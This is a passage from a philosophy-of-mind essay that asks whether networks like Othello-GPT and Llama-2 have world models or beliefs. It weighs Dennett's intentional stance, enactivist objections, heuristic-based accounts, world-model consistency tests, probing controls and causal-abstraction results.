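In *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, Slors (2015) works out how Dennett's theory would have to change. He points out that philosophers still disagree about what patterns are and in what sense they are real, so Dennett's appeal to them hasn't convinced sceptics. He would rather base the reality of beliefs on Ur-intentionality, a basic directedness that exists whether or not anyone ascribes it. Evolution and individual learning set creatures up to respond to certain things. People also shape one another's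 responses by teaching skills, rules and eventually language, and this is how the basic directedness develops into belief.

The other change concerns who can take the intentional stance. Dennett holds that we can discern beliefs only by taking the stance, so it would be circular for him to explain the stance as a way of discerning beliefs. Slors avoids this circularity by describing what people do when they use words such as "belief" with one another. On his account, the stance is a human social practice, and a thermostat plays no part in the way of life that practice belongs to.

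With these changes, the Othello network's predictive success no longer implies that it has beliefs about discs. It isn't clear that the network has even Ur-intentionality. Training did set it up to respond in certain ways, which is a reason to think it does. But Hutto and Myin say that basic cognition is best modelled on the activities of living systems, and a lower penalty didn't benefit the network in the way a fly benefits a frog. An enactivist could accept or deny that the network has Ur-intentionality and still deny that its states have content.

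Proponents of the revised view must explain how social practices produce content. Roberts was surprised that Hutto and Myin said so little about this in their first book, given how much they demanded of other theories. Other critics argued that if the Hard Problem defeats those theories, it must defeat a social theory too. Hutto and Myin reply that their rivals limit themselves to covariation, structure and biological function, while a social account can also draw on anthropology and developmental psychology. They only sketch such an account in their second book, and enactivists are still arguing about it. Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, tries to repair the strategy with ecological psychology and the view that social norms don't describe anything.

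In *From Deed to Word*, Moyal-Sharrock rejects the claim that minds with content differ in kind from more basic ones, because she sees contentful practices as an extension of action. If she is right, an enactivist can't exclude the network because it lacks a special property that only language users have. The enactivist would have to argue instead that the network doesn't take part in the activities from which language grew.

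### Move lists and human text

If content depends on linguistic practice, it might matter what a network learned from. Nobody played the synthetic Othello games or used them to assert anything. "Illegal move" is a standard that researchers apply to the network's output, and it was not part of the training penalty. On Hutto and Myin's view, a network trained this way is about as far from a contentful practice as a network can be.

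Records of human games are a little closer. A chess transcript is public notation, and a scorer who writes "Nf3" when the knight went somewhere else has made a mistake. But a network trained on transcripts only predicts their continuations, and nobody judges its predictions by what happened on a board.

Llama-2 learned from text in which people made many claims that could be wrong. When someone writes that Lyon is south of Paris, others can challenge the claim, and the writer may have to defend or retract it. An enactivist can readily say that such sentences have content. It is harder to say whether a network trained to continue them takes part in the practice of making and defending claims, or has only learned from the text that practice produced.

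Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that claims about the linguistic abilities of language models assume that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture, and that data could contain all of it. On their enactive view, language is something people do together. It requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, which means that a being's continued existence depends on what it does. Stephen Downes objected that he knew of nobody who thinks language models are complete in these ways, but his objection doesn't address the point about participation.

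The models' fluency has since made some writers on embodied cognition less comfortable. The preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered* points out that enactive theories had long deemed such linguistic competence impossible for anything without a living being's meaningful perspective on the world, which enactivists call sense-making. It argues that either language models make sense of things without a biological body, or linguistic competence doesn't require sense-making. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, examines how people and models interact, using theories that treat cognition as embodied, embedded, enacted and extended.

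Hutto and Myin face a slightly different version of the dilemma, because they think contentful practices develop out of basic, contentless ways of engaging with the world. If a language model has the competence without that basis, they could say that producing fluent sentences falls short of mastering the practice, or they could give up the claim that the practice needs such a basis. The second option would mean abandoning much of their account of where content comes from.

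Later training on human preferences makes the first answer less secure than for a pure next-token predictor, because it resembles the way people train one another to follow shared norms. A user can also challenge a chatbot's claim, and the chatbot may withdraw it. The chatbot may then be answering to a standard, or only producing the words of someone who does. Leighton asks a similar question in *Do LLMs Speak?*, namely whether a model that outputs "The capital of France is Paris" has said something. An enactivist who requires a living body will deny that the chatbot answers to a standard, however the conversation goes, while one who requires only participation has to look at what the model does in such exchanges.

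Even if Llama-2's sentences about cities are genuine claims, it doesn't follow that the direction from which a probe reads latitude has content too. Slors holds that human beliefs characterise how a whole person responds to the world, and that it would be a mistake to look for them among the mechanisms that cause behaviour. By the same reasoning, a language model that took part in linguistic practice might have something like beliefs about where Paris is, while the states that researchers decode and edit would still only covary with latitude and influence what the model writes. Training on human text would then bring the model as a whole closer to having content, but the enactivist could still deny content to the decoded coordinates, as with the Othello board.

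## Whether the world-model description predicts better than its rivals

Dennett and the instrumentalist both justify describing the Othello network as having a board by how well that description predicts. But Ptolemy's astronomy also made good predictions, and astronomers dropped it once they had something better. The board description therefore has to be judged against other descriptions of the same network, and researchers have offered several since 2024.

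### A bag of local rules

In mid-2024, student researchers in a training programme that Neel Nanda created investigated how the network computes the board from a list of moves. They concluded that it probably has no single procedure for this. It seems to apply many rules, each covering a small part of the board, and add up the results.

The students used the linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" to look for individual neurons (single numbers inside a layer) that push the activation along the probes' directions. One neuron in the second layer becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the encoded state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". An earlier neuron keeps it inactive if B4 is empty. This rule goes wrong when the disc on B4 or C4 still belongs to the player whose turn it is, and later layers then correct the encoded board. The rule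 also doesn't carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

The students found something similar in how the network gets from the board to its moves. A move to a given square is legal if the surrounding discs form one of 15 to 18 arrangements, which makes 1,036 arrangements for the whole board. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons each detected some group of these arrangements almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed other moves. In the last layer, switching them off raised the probability of the matching move by 15%, which means these neurons normally lower it. The students suggested that this evens out the probabilities, since the training games consisted of random legal moves.

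Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, thinks these findings complicate the case for a world model. She had doubted the first Othello study because its nonlinear probe might have been computing the board state itself. The linear probes impressed her, especially after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. But she also expects a world model to be compressed and easy to use, like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that shows where the planets will be. A bag of local rules seems to her more like Ptolemy's epicycles. The rules give mostly accurate answers, but one couldn't adapt them to a ten-by-ten board. The Othello network would fail that test whatever it had learned, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. She notes that, as far as she knew, nobody had peer-reviewed the analysis, and that the students themselves couldn't rule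 out that the network also has a single succinct algorithm.

The students' account conflicts with the board description less than it first appears to. The A4 neuron affects what the probe reads on B4, C4 and D4, and the later neurons respond to arrangements of discs. So the network still represents the board, which one set of rules computes and another uses. The students reject the idea of a tidy procedure for computing and using the board, but the weak definition of a world model never required one. Edits should work equally well on either account. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and made simple edits along their directions, which steered the network almost perfectly to moves legal on the edited board.

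Some readers of the analysis also pointed out that it is hard to say how a bag of rules differs from an algorithm. A short program with a few nested loops can find all the legal moves in a position. Running it involves a long series of local checks, and if those checks ran in parallel, an observer wouldn't see the loops. An eight-layer network can't replay sixty moves in sequence. It also can't look up the finished board from the previous turn, since each layer has access only to what earlier layers computed for earlier moves. Even a well-designed network of this shape might therefore need many partial rules. If a short recipe generated all of them, the bag would be an algorithm. The A4 rule is some evidence against such a recipe, which would presumably produce the same rule for other squares.

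### What a longer description buys

Suppose the board description is simple but slightly inaccurate, and a full list of local rules is more accurate but much longer. We can compare them using Dennett's bit-counting. The following numbers are invented.

We want to describe a series of yes-or-no judgements, each about whether the network gives a certain square a high probability as the next move. The board rule ("work out the position and find the legal moves") takes 2,000 bits to state and gets 2% of the judgements wrong. The list of heuristics takes 12,000 bits and gets 0.5% wrong. Listing the exceptions takes another 0.141 bits per judgement for the board rule and 0.045 for the heuristics, by the entropy formula used for the dot frames. The bit map takes one bit per judgement.

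| Judgements | Board rule | List of heuristics | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,400 | 12,500 | 10,000 |
| 104,000 | 16,700 | 16,700 | 104,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 143,400 | 57,400 | 1,000,000 |

With 10,000 judgements, the list is longer than the bit map, so it doesn't count as a real pattern. But it saves 0.096 bits per judgement, which makes up for its extra 10,000 bits after about 104,000 judgements. A game of Othello yields up to 60 × 60 = 3,600 judgements, so this takes only about 29 games.

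With enough games, the list and its exceptions also take more bits than the network's own weights. The Othello network has about 25 million weights, which take 400 million bits at 16 bits each and predict its outputs without error. At 0.045 bits per judgement, the list's exceptions alone would exceed 400 million bits after about 2.4 million games, and the synthetic training set contained 20 million. If only length mattered, the weights would then be the best description of the network.

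In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) accept that good explanations compress data, but point out that a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original. They argue that an explanation must compress data in a way that aids understanding.

Using a description also takes calculation, which the sums above leave out. Suppose one judgement takes 100 steps with the board rule and 1,000 with the list. The list then saves 0.096 bits but takes 900 extra steps, or about 9,400 steps per bit saved. Anyone unwilling to use that many steps to save a bit should keep the board rule, however much data there is. Someone for whom mistakes matter a great deal, such as an engineer looking for the network's rare illegal moves, might accept the extra steps. Dennett had already allowed for this trade-off when he let Jones profit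 from a cruder pattern by placing more bets.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also split the description length into the complexity of an explanation and the information needed to correct it. Instead of minimising the sum, they fix how much error is acceptable and look for the least complex explanation within that limit. The board rule is then preferred under a 2% limit but not under a 1% limit, whatever the number of judgements. The choice of explanation no longer depends on the amount of data, but someone still has to choose the limit. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power.

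### Churchland's better pattern

The list of heuristics is the Othello network's closest equivalent to the better pattern that Churchland expected neuroscience to find in people, because it comes from studying the mechanism and seems likely to give more accurate predictions.

Churchland's hunch might come true, but on Dennett's account a better pattern wouldn't make the old one unreal. In the invented example, the board rule saves about 857,000 bits on a million judgements whether or not anyone has written the list. People might stop using a pattern because they had a better one, but the old one would still be in the data. Whether they stopped would depend on how much time and effort the better one took to use. If neuroscience took a week to predict a sentence, people would keep using folk psychology.

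Ladyman and Ross measure efficiency by computation, so their clause against redundant patterns wouldn't help Churchland exclude the board in favor of a list that takes ten times as many steps to use.

The Othello case is also weaker for the eliminativist because the students' account still depends on the board description. Churchland hoped for a science that could do without the word "belief", but the students' rules mention B4, C4 and "yours", and the students found them with probes trained on boards. Their account refines the board description and can't replace it. A replacement would have to describe what the neurons do without mentioning squares or discs, and still predict the moves at least as well for the same effort. The full list of weights doesn't mention squares or discs, but it doesn't predict the moves as well for the same effort.

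### Different routes to the same place

All of this assumes that the board rule is only slightly inaccurate. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to check this kind of assumption using only a network's outputs. The paper considers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. In these worlds, two histories that lead to the same state have exactly the same possible continuations, while for two that lead to different states, some continuation is possible after one and not the other. The second fact comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in formal language theory. If a network tracks the state, its outputs should be consistent with both facts.

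Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss a model's failure to track the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the position, will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Their compression test uses two histories that reach the same state. The network generates 30 continuations of the first, and the researchers check whether it would also accept each of them after the second, which means giving every step a probability above 1%. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them. Their distinction test uses two histories that reach different states and the shortest continuations that are possible after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the network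 also separates, accepting them after the first history but not the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the network separates that really are possible only after the first history.

For their main experiment, they turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions ("north, east, …") between 4,580 intersections, and trained three networks to predict the next turn. One was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and one on random walks. They also tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained in 2022. A perfect score is 1.

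| Network trained on | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Yet it usually failed to treat two routes to the same intersection alike. A probe can therefore decode a location from a network even when the network's behaviour doesn't consistently depend on that location.

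The compression test is strict, however. If each of the 30 continuations had an independent 2.3% chance of causing a disagreement, half of all pairs would fail, which is the score of the network trained on random walks. That network might therefore have a good map and make occasional random errors. To test this, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only where a route would otherwise have been impossible. The network trained on random walks needed streets that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then randomly corrupted routes from the true map at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. So the network's errors weren't random, though some might come from errors in tracking the taxi's position rather than from a bad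 map. This method can't distinguish between the two.

They also forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a way to the destination. Without detours, 99% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were valid. This fell to 66% with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, and to 6% with a 10% chance. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

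The Othello networks split in the same way. When 10% of the moves were replaced with the legal moves the network ranked lowest, only 1% of games stayed valid for the network trained on championship games. For the network trained on synthetic games, at least 96% stayed valid at every rate of detours. This matters because Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues based their case for an inner board on the synthetic-game network, and the students studied a network of the same kind. Whatever collection of rules the synthetic-game network uses, its moves depend on the position and hardly at all on the order of the earlier moves.

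The compression test may be partly unfair to the championship network. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so a network that predicts their moves well will give many legal moves a probability near the 1% cut-off, and small differences between two histories will push some of those moves across it. This may explain part of the network's zero on the test, but it can't explain why the network went on to play illegal moves in the detours.

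### From orbits to forces

A network might track the state of its world perfectly while predicting the next item and still be unable to use that state for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's mechanics also gave the force on it and applied to problems beyond orbits. Their test was meant to show whether a trained network is more like Kepler's laws or Newton's mechanics.

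Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of positions. It predicted the next position in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its force predictions at the other points were poor.

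On a larger set of systems, they searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predicted force strengths. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance, and each of the other four samples gave a different, equally strange formula. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

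In these simulations a planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the paths alone might not be enough to work out the force. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true values of the force from every test system in the extra training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the recovered law was again wrong.

They applied a more general version of the test to Othello. They assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained a network further on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 such sets. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that reach the same board, and unrelated answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 on same-board pairs and 0.624 on different-board pairs. A network that started from random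 weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so the earlier training hadn't improved either score.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. When they trained one to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. A second rival to the board description is therefore that the network keeps only as much of the board as the next move requires. Vafa and colleagues regard the students' analysis as support for their own conclusion that the networks rely on heuristics.

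The Othello part of this evidence is weaker than the planetary part. A network that encodes the board square by square will naturally give similar answers for two boards that differ by a disc or two. The test counts this as a failure to distinguish them, although it is often a sensible way to generalise. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could explain some of the grouping. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues read nearly every square correctly, including many that made no difference to the next move, so their network, at least, encodes more than a set of legal moves.

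In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure with planets to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network had to learn from the data which bins lie next to each other. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network's token vectors with an *R*² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network without accurate distances can hardly compute a force that depends on them. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the learned map depends on the number of bins and the amount of data. By their formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

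Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, for a single planet around a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With 100 past positions, linear probes decoded the shape of the planet's ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With two positions, the *R*² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

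The second network has little choice, though. If *r*ᵢ is the planet's position at step *i* and Δ*t* is the time between steps, then for short steps

*r*ᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ₋₁ + Δ*t*² × acceleration

The network gets the two past positions, so to predict the next one it has to compute something close to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. This makes it less surprising that a probe finds the force. Decoding the force also doesn't show that the network could apply it to a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had tested.

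The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately over many steps, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network could handle radically unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this. Their results favor Kepler's description of the planets if the better description is the one that predicts familiar orbits best.

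### When failure is noise

Dennett lets a pattern be real even if it doesn't fit many cases, so a defender of the board description could try to count every failure outside the training data as noise. Similarly, a mercury thermometer measures temperature within its working range even though it is useless at 500 °C.

The championship network's failure on rare legal moves can't be excused in the same way as a thermometer's failure when its mercury boils. Anyone who describes a device as a thermometer can say in advance roughly where its limits are. In Othello, a bad move produces another board with the same rules, so someone who says that the network tracks the board should expect it to handle rare legal moves as well as common ones. When it doesn't, they have described it wrongly, even if they predicted its moves in ordinary championship games.

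A narrower description, that the championship network follows the board in games like those that experts play, does better. The qualification takes few extra bits, and it turns most of the exceptions into cases that the description predicts. Noise under the broader description becomes part of the pattern under the narrower one, as it did for Brown. In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the championship network would have a local world model.

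Other failures count for less, because the board description gave no reason to expect success. It doesn't imply that a network trained further on 100 randomly labelled boards will learn to use the discs it encodes. The force experiment falls in between. A network could encode the masses, positions and velocities and still learn the force badly from a few examples. But the formulas were odd and changed from one sample to the next, which is hard to explain if the network had a Newtonian description of the planets ready to use.

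Detours are a milder test for the network trained on synthetic games. Those games are random and contain plenty of bad moves, so a detour doesn't take the network far from its training data. The edits that produced unreachable boards did take it far from that data, and the board description predicted its moves in those cases too.

### From small networks to large ones

Most of these results come from small networks with one task, and it isn't obvious what they imply for large language models. The Othello network has 25 million weights, which may be far more than its game requires, so it may have room for thousands of special rules. A language model has many more weights but also vastly more to learn, which might favour compact methods that work in many contexts. Mitchell similarly guesses that limited memory, speed and energy, together with a changing environment, force people to form abstract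 models, and that machines may need similar constraints to do so.

Some evidence supports each side. Mitchell cites work that found collections of heuristics behind the arithmetic of language models, and she suspects that the models of early 2025 relied on such collections at a much larger scale. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess program, internally represents the best moves for later turns. In some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations, which makes it less like a bag of heuristics. But Leela learned to choose good moves and receives the board as input, so this finding doesn't show what a next-item predictor will learn from transcripts.

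The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues also tested language models with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible matched in only 21% of cases. Scores for the other models ranged from 8% to 53%. The researchers couldn't see the probabilities of individual tokens, so they asked the models in words whether each further clue was possible, and they counted even one inconsistent answer out of five as a failure. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

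The planet experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that size alone may not determine which solution a network learns. Longer token vectors improved the learned map only up to a point, and whether the probes found an ellipse or a force depended on how many past positions the network could see. Language models read numbers as tokens and have very long contexts, the two features that hindered Newton's description in these experiments. They might therefore tend towards Kepler's kind of solution in similar tasks, though nobody can safely infer this from networks trained on a single planet.

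Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who expect general-purpose systems to have only local world models, cite an earlier study of a language model that read descriptions of a series of actions in a small, restricted setting. Probes decoded the resulting state from the model's activations with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. The three researchers consider this reasonable evidence that the model does more than memorise surface statistics, but it doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour depends on heuristics. Answering that would require finding where the decoded state stops predicting what the model does, which probe accuracy on familiar texts doesn't measure.

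## Whether the pattern belongs to the network or to the interpreter

Goldstein and Levinstein considered the possibility that a probe that recovers the Othello board from a network's activations is itself working out the board from the list of moves. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT and most language models, almost certainly gives every input a different activation before training, when its weights are random, if one ignores rounding. A flexible enough probe could therefore get every square right even if the network had learned nothing.

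The same doubt applies to interventions. Researchers need a map between squares and activations before they can make an edit, and a flexible enough map might produce the right moves by itself.

### What the probe adds

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to find out how much of a probe's success comes from memorising. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones. In a test about parts of speech, every occurrence of "cat" might get the label 3 and every occurrence of "run" the label 1. The network can't have encoded labels made up afterwards, so a probe that learns them must have memorised which word goes with which number. Suppose two probes both name 95% of the real parts of speech correctly, but the first also gets 90% of the random labels right and the second only 30%. The second probe gives much better evidence about the network.

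Control tasks suit words because the same words keep coming up. They would help less with Othello, where almost every long list of moves is new. A test on held-out games already rules out memorising, since the probe has never received those lists, but the probe could itself be computing the board from the moves.

One way to check whether the pattern belongs to the network or to the probe is to compare the trained network with an untrained one. In the 2022 Othello study, the nonlinear probe read the board far better from the trained network. But the untrained activations also determine the board, so a much more powerful probe could in principle have read it perfectly from both networks. Training made the board easier to read, by an amount that depends on the probe.

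Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's description-length probing, from 2020, counts a probe's complexity against it. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender knows the labels. The sender can convey the labels by transmitting a probe and then listing its mistakes. The description length is the number of bits needed for the probe plus the number needed for the mistakes. Gładziejewski uses the same kind of sum to repair Dennett's test.

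The error rates for Othello show how this might work for a single square. Suppose each weight takes 8 bits and the nonlinear probe has 128 units in its middle layer, which gives it 65,920 weights, compared with 1,536 for a linear probe. Listing the labels outright takes about 1.53 bits per label. The totals, in bits, are as follows.

| How the sender transmits the labels | 100,000 positions | 1,000,000 positions |
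|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 153,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Linear probe, black and white | 106,000 | 946,000 |
| Nonlinear probe, black and white | 541,000 | 669,000 |
| Linear probe, "mine" and "yours" | 16,000 | 54,000 |

With 100,000 positions, the description using the nonlinear probe is more than three times as long as the bare list. With a million, it is shorter than the list. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" gives a far shorter description in both cases, and a receiver who wants to know the colours needs only one more rule, "on White's turns, mine means white". Much of the nonlinear probe's extra complexity therefore encoded that rule less concisely.

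### Maps made from word counts

With geography, the interpreter may be reading a pattern that was already in the text. People often mention neighbouring places together, so a table of how often place names occur together contains information about distance.

Suppose a railway is 100 kilometres long, and the number of texts mentioning a town together with the eastern terminus is 10 plus the town's distance in kilometres from the western end. A linear probe can recover the town's position by subtracting 10 from the count. Real counts are much less regular, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that researchers have found rough linear models of this kind in word counts at least since latent semantic analysis, a method for compressing tables of word counts. The paper introducing GloVe, a well-known way of turning words into lists of numbers, included simple linear compressions of the counts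 among its baselines, and their performance came remarkably close to that of the finished system.

The compression matters because finding a linear map in the full table would mean very little. A full table might have 50,000 columns for 1,000 towns, and a linear probe with 50,000 weights can almost always fit 1,000 positions exactly, even if they are random. The result is interesting because a rough map survives when one keeps only the few dimensions along which the counts vary most.

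For this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't think Gurnee and Tegmark's probes show that Llama-2 has learned a map of the world. A fair comparison would fit the same regression to compressed counts from similar text and test it on the same held-out places. If the regression did as well with the counts, a probe's success would no longer distinguish the network from a table of counts.

A realist could still say that the network contains a map, since one way to acquire a map is to summarise many texts. Llama-2 receives the tokens of a name as input, not the counts, and whatever it retains from the training text is in its weights. So whether the map meets the "learned" condition depends on whether "the data" means the prompt or the whole training text. The comparison with counts would show how much the network had done beyond counting.

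### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interventions seem to avoid the trouble with probes, because the network's own output determines whether an edit has worked. Causal abstraction is a general theory of such tests. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define when a physical system carries out a computation.

They have an old problem in mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if carrying out a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also affect one another as the parts of the computation do. Causal abstraction makes that requirement exact. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that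 interventions have the same results in both:

τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps *i* to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's resulting state to values of the algorithm's variables.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation. Two matching pairs count as the same, and so do two mismatched pairs. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two answers.

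In a simplified version of their example, every object is a 0 or a 1, and a network computes

*p* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, *q* = |*x*₃ − *x*₄|, output = |*p* − *q*|

A 0 means "same" throughout. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the network gets *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 and outputs 1, for "different". For the input 0, 1, 0, 0, it gets *p* = 1. If we copy that value of *p* into the run on the first input, the output becomes |1 − 1| = 0, or "same". The algorithm gives the same result if we change its verdict on the first pair from "match" to "mismatch", since both pairs are now mismatched. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and Millière's test for subject-verb agreement works the same way. If every swap of *p* or *q* gives the result the algorithm predicts, the network matches the algorithm perfectly.

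In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. When Geiger and others trained a network on the task, they found a match only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same points with a new set of axes. Their definition therefore allows a translation before the match, so whether a network matches an algorithm depends on which translations one accepts.

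They also show how strange the results can be if that class is too broad. For example, a circuit might compute the final answer in one step from all four inputs, and separately record whether the first pair matches. A suitable translation makes this circuit an instance of the two-step algorithm. But to change its verdict on the first pair, an experimenter has to rewire the circuit so that the step that produces the answer ignores the first pair, instead of just setting a value. The vehicle of "the first pair matches" would then be an operation someone could perform on the circuit, rather than an inner state that a realist could point to.

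### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if one accepts every invertible translation. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
- Every input produces a different activation at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
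- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that copy in values from runs on other inputs, as in the example above. Roughly, it holds because the map itself can do the computing. Each input produces a different activation, so the map can recover the inputs behind an edited activation and compute what the algorithm would do with them. Every output is reachable, so the map can then select an activation that makes the network give that answer.

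The theorem doesn't apply to the small network above because that network discards information. With zeros and ones, comparing *x*₁ with *x*₃ and *x*₂ with *x*₄ always leads to the same final answer as comparing the original pairs, so nobody could tell from the outputs which comparisons the network makes. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both give *p* = 0 and *q* = 0, although *x*₁ equals *x*₃ only in the first. No map from *p* and *q*, however complicated, can recover that comparison. If the same layer also contained an unused copy of the four inputs, a flexible map might match the rival algorithm too. Large networks tend to preserve their inputs in this way, so the theorem matters for them.

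Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps could be found in practice. They trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs, where each object was a list of four numbers. They also trained maps to make the network's response to swaps agree with the algorithm. With linear maps, agreement with the two-comparison algorithm fell substantially in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% agreement even on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, stayed at about 50% under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, so a map that exists in theory may be hard to find.

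The other experiment used Pythia, a set of openly available language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, none of which could do the task. So the match can succeed even when the theorem's last condition fails.

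These results undermine any argument that infers an inner algorithm directly from a successful intervention. They are less of a problem for the Othello experiments, because the researchers fitted their maps differently. Sutter and colleagues adjusted each map until swaps produced the outputs they wanted. The Othello researchers fitted their probes only to read the board, without using the network's moves, so the fitting did not guarantee that editing the activations would change the moves to match.

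Sutter and colleagues also found that a map fitted on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with different names. They had proved only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. They therefore think generalisation should play a crucial role in judging such matches. Geiger and colleagues similarly hold that questions about implementation and representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Futrell and Mahowald cite Sutter and colleagues' work as a reason for care, though not for giving up on interventions.

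Limiting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer, however. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Maxime Méloux and others showed that many algorithms can match the same network. If several algorithms fit equally well, researchers have to decide whether they describe the same thing in different ways or really disagree.

### Brown and Jones interpret Ella

Dennett faces the same choice about people. He calls Davidson's analogy with the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales flawed and develops the case of Ella instead.

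Brown and Jones agree about the general shape of Ella's beliefs and desires but idealise it differently, so they sometimes make different bets. When both are wrong, both attribute the error to noise. When only one is right, that seems to count in his favour, but over the years each may win about as often as the other, with no pattern in the wins that would help either of them improve.

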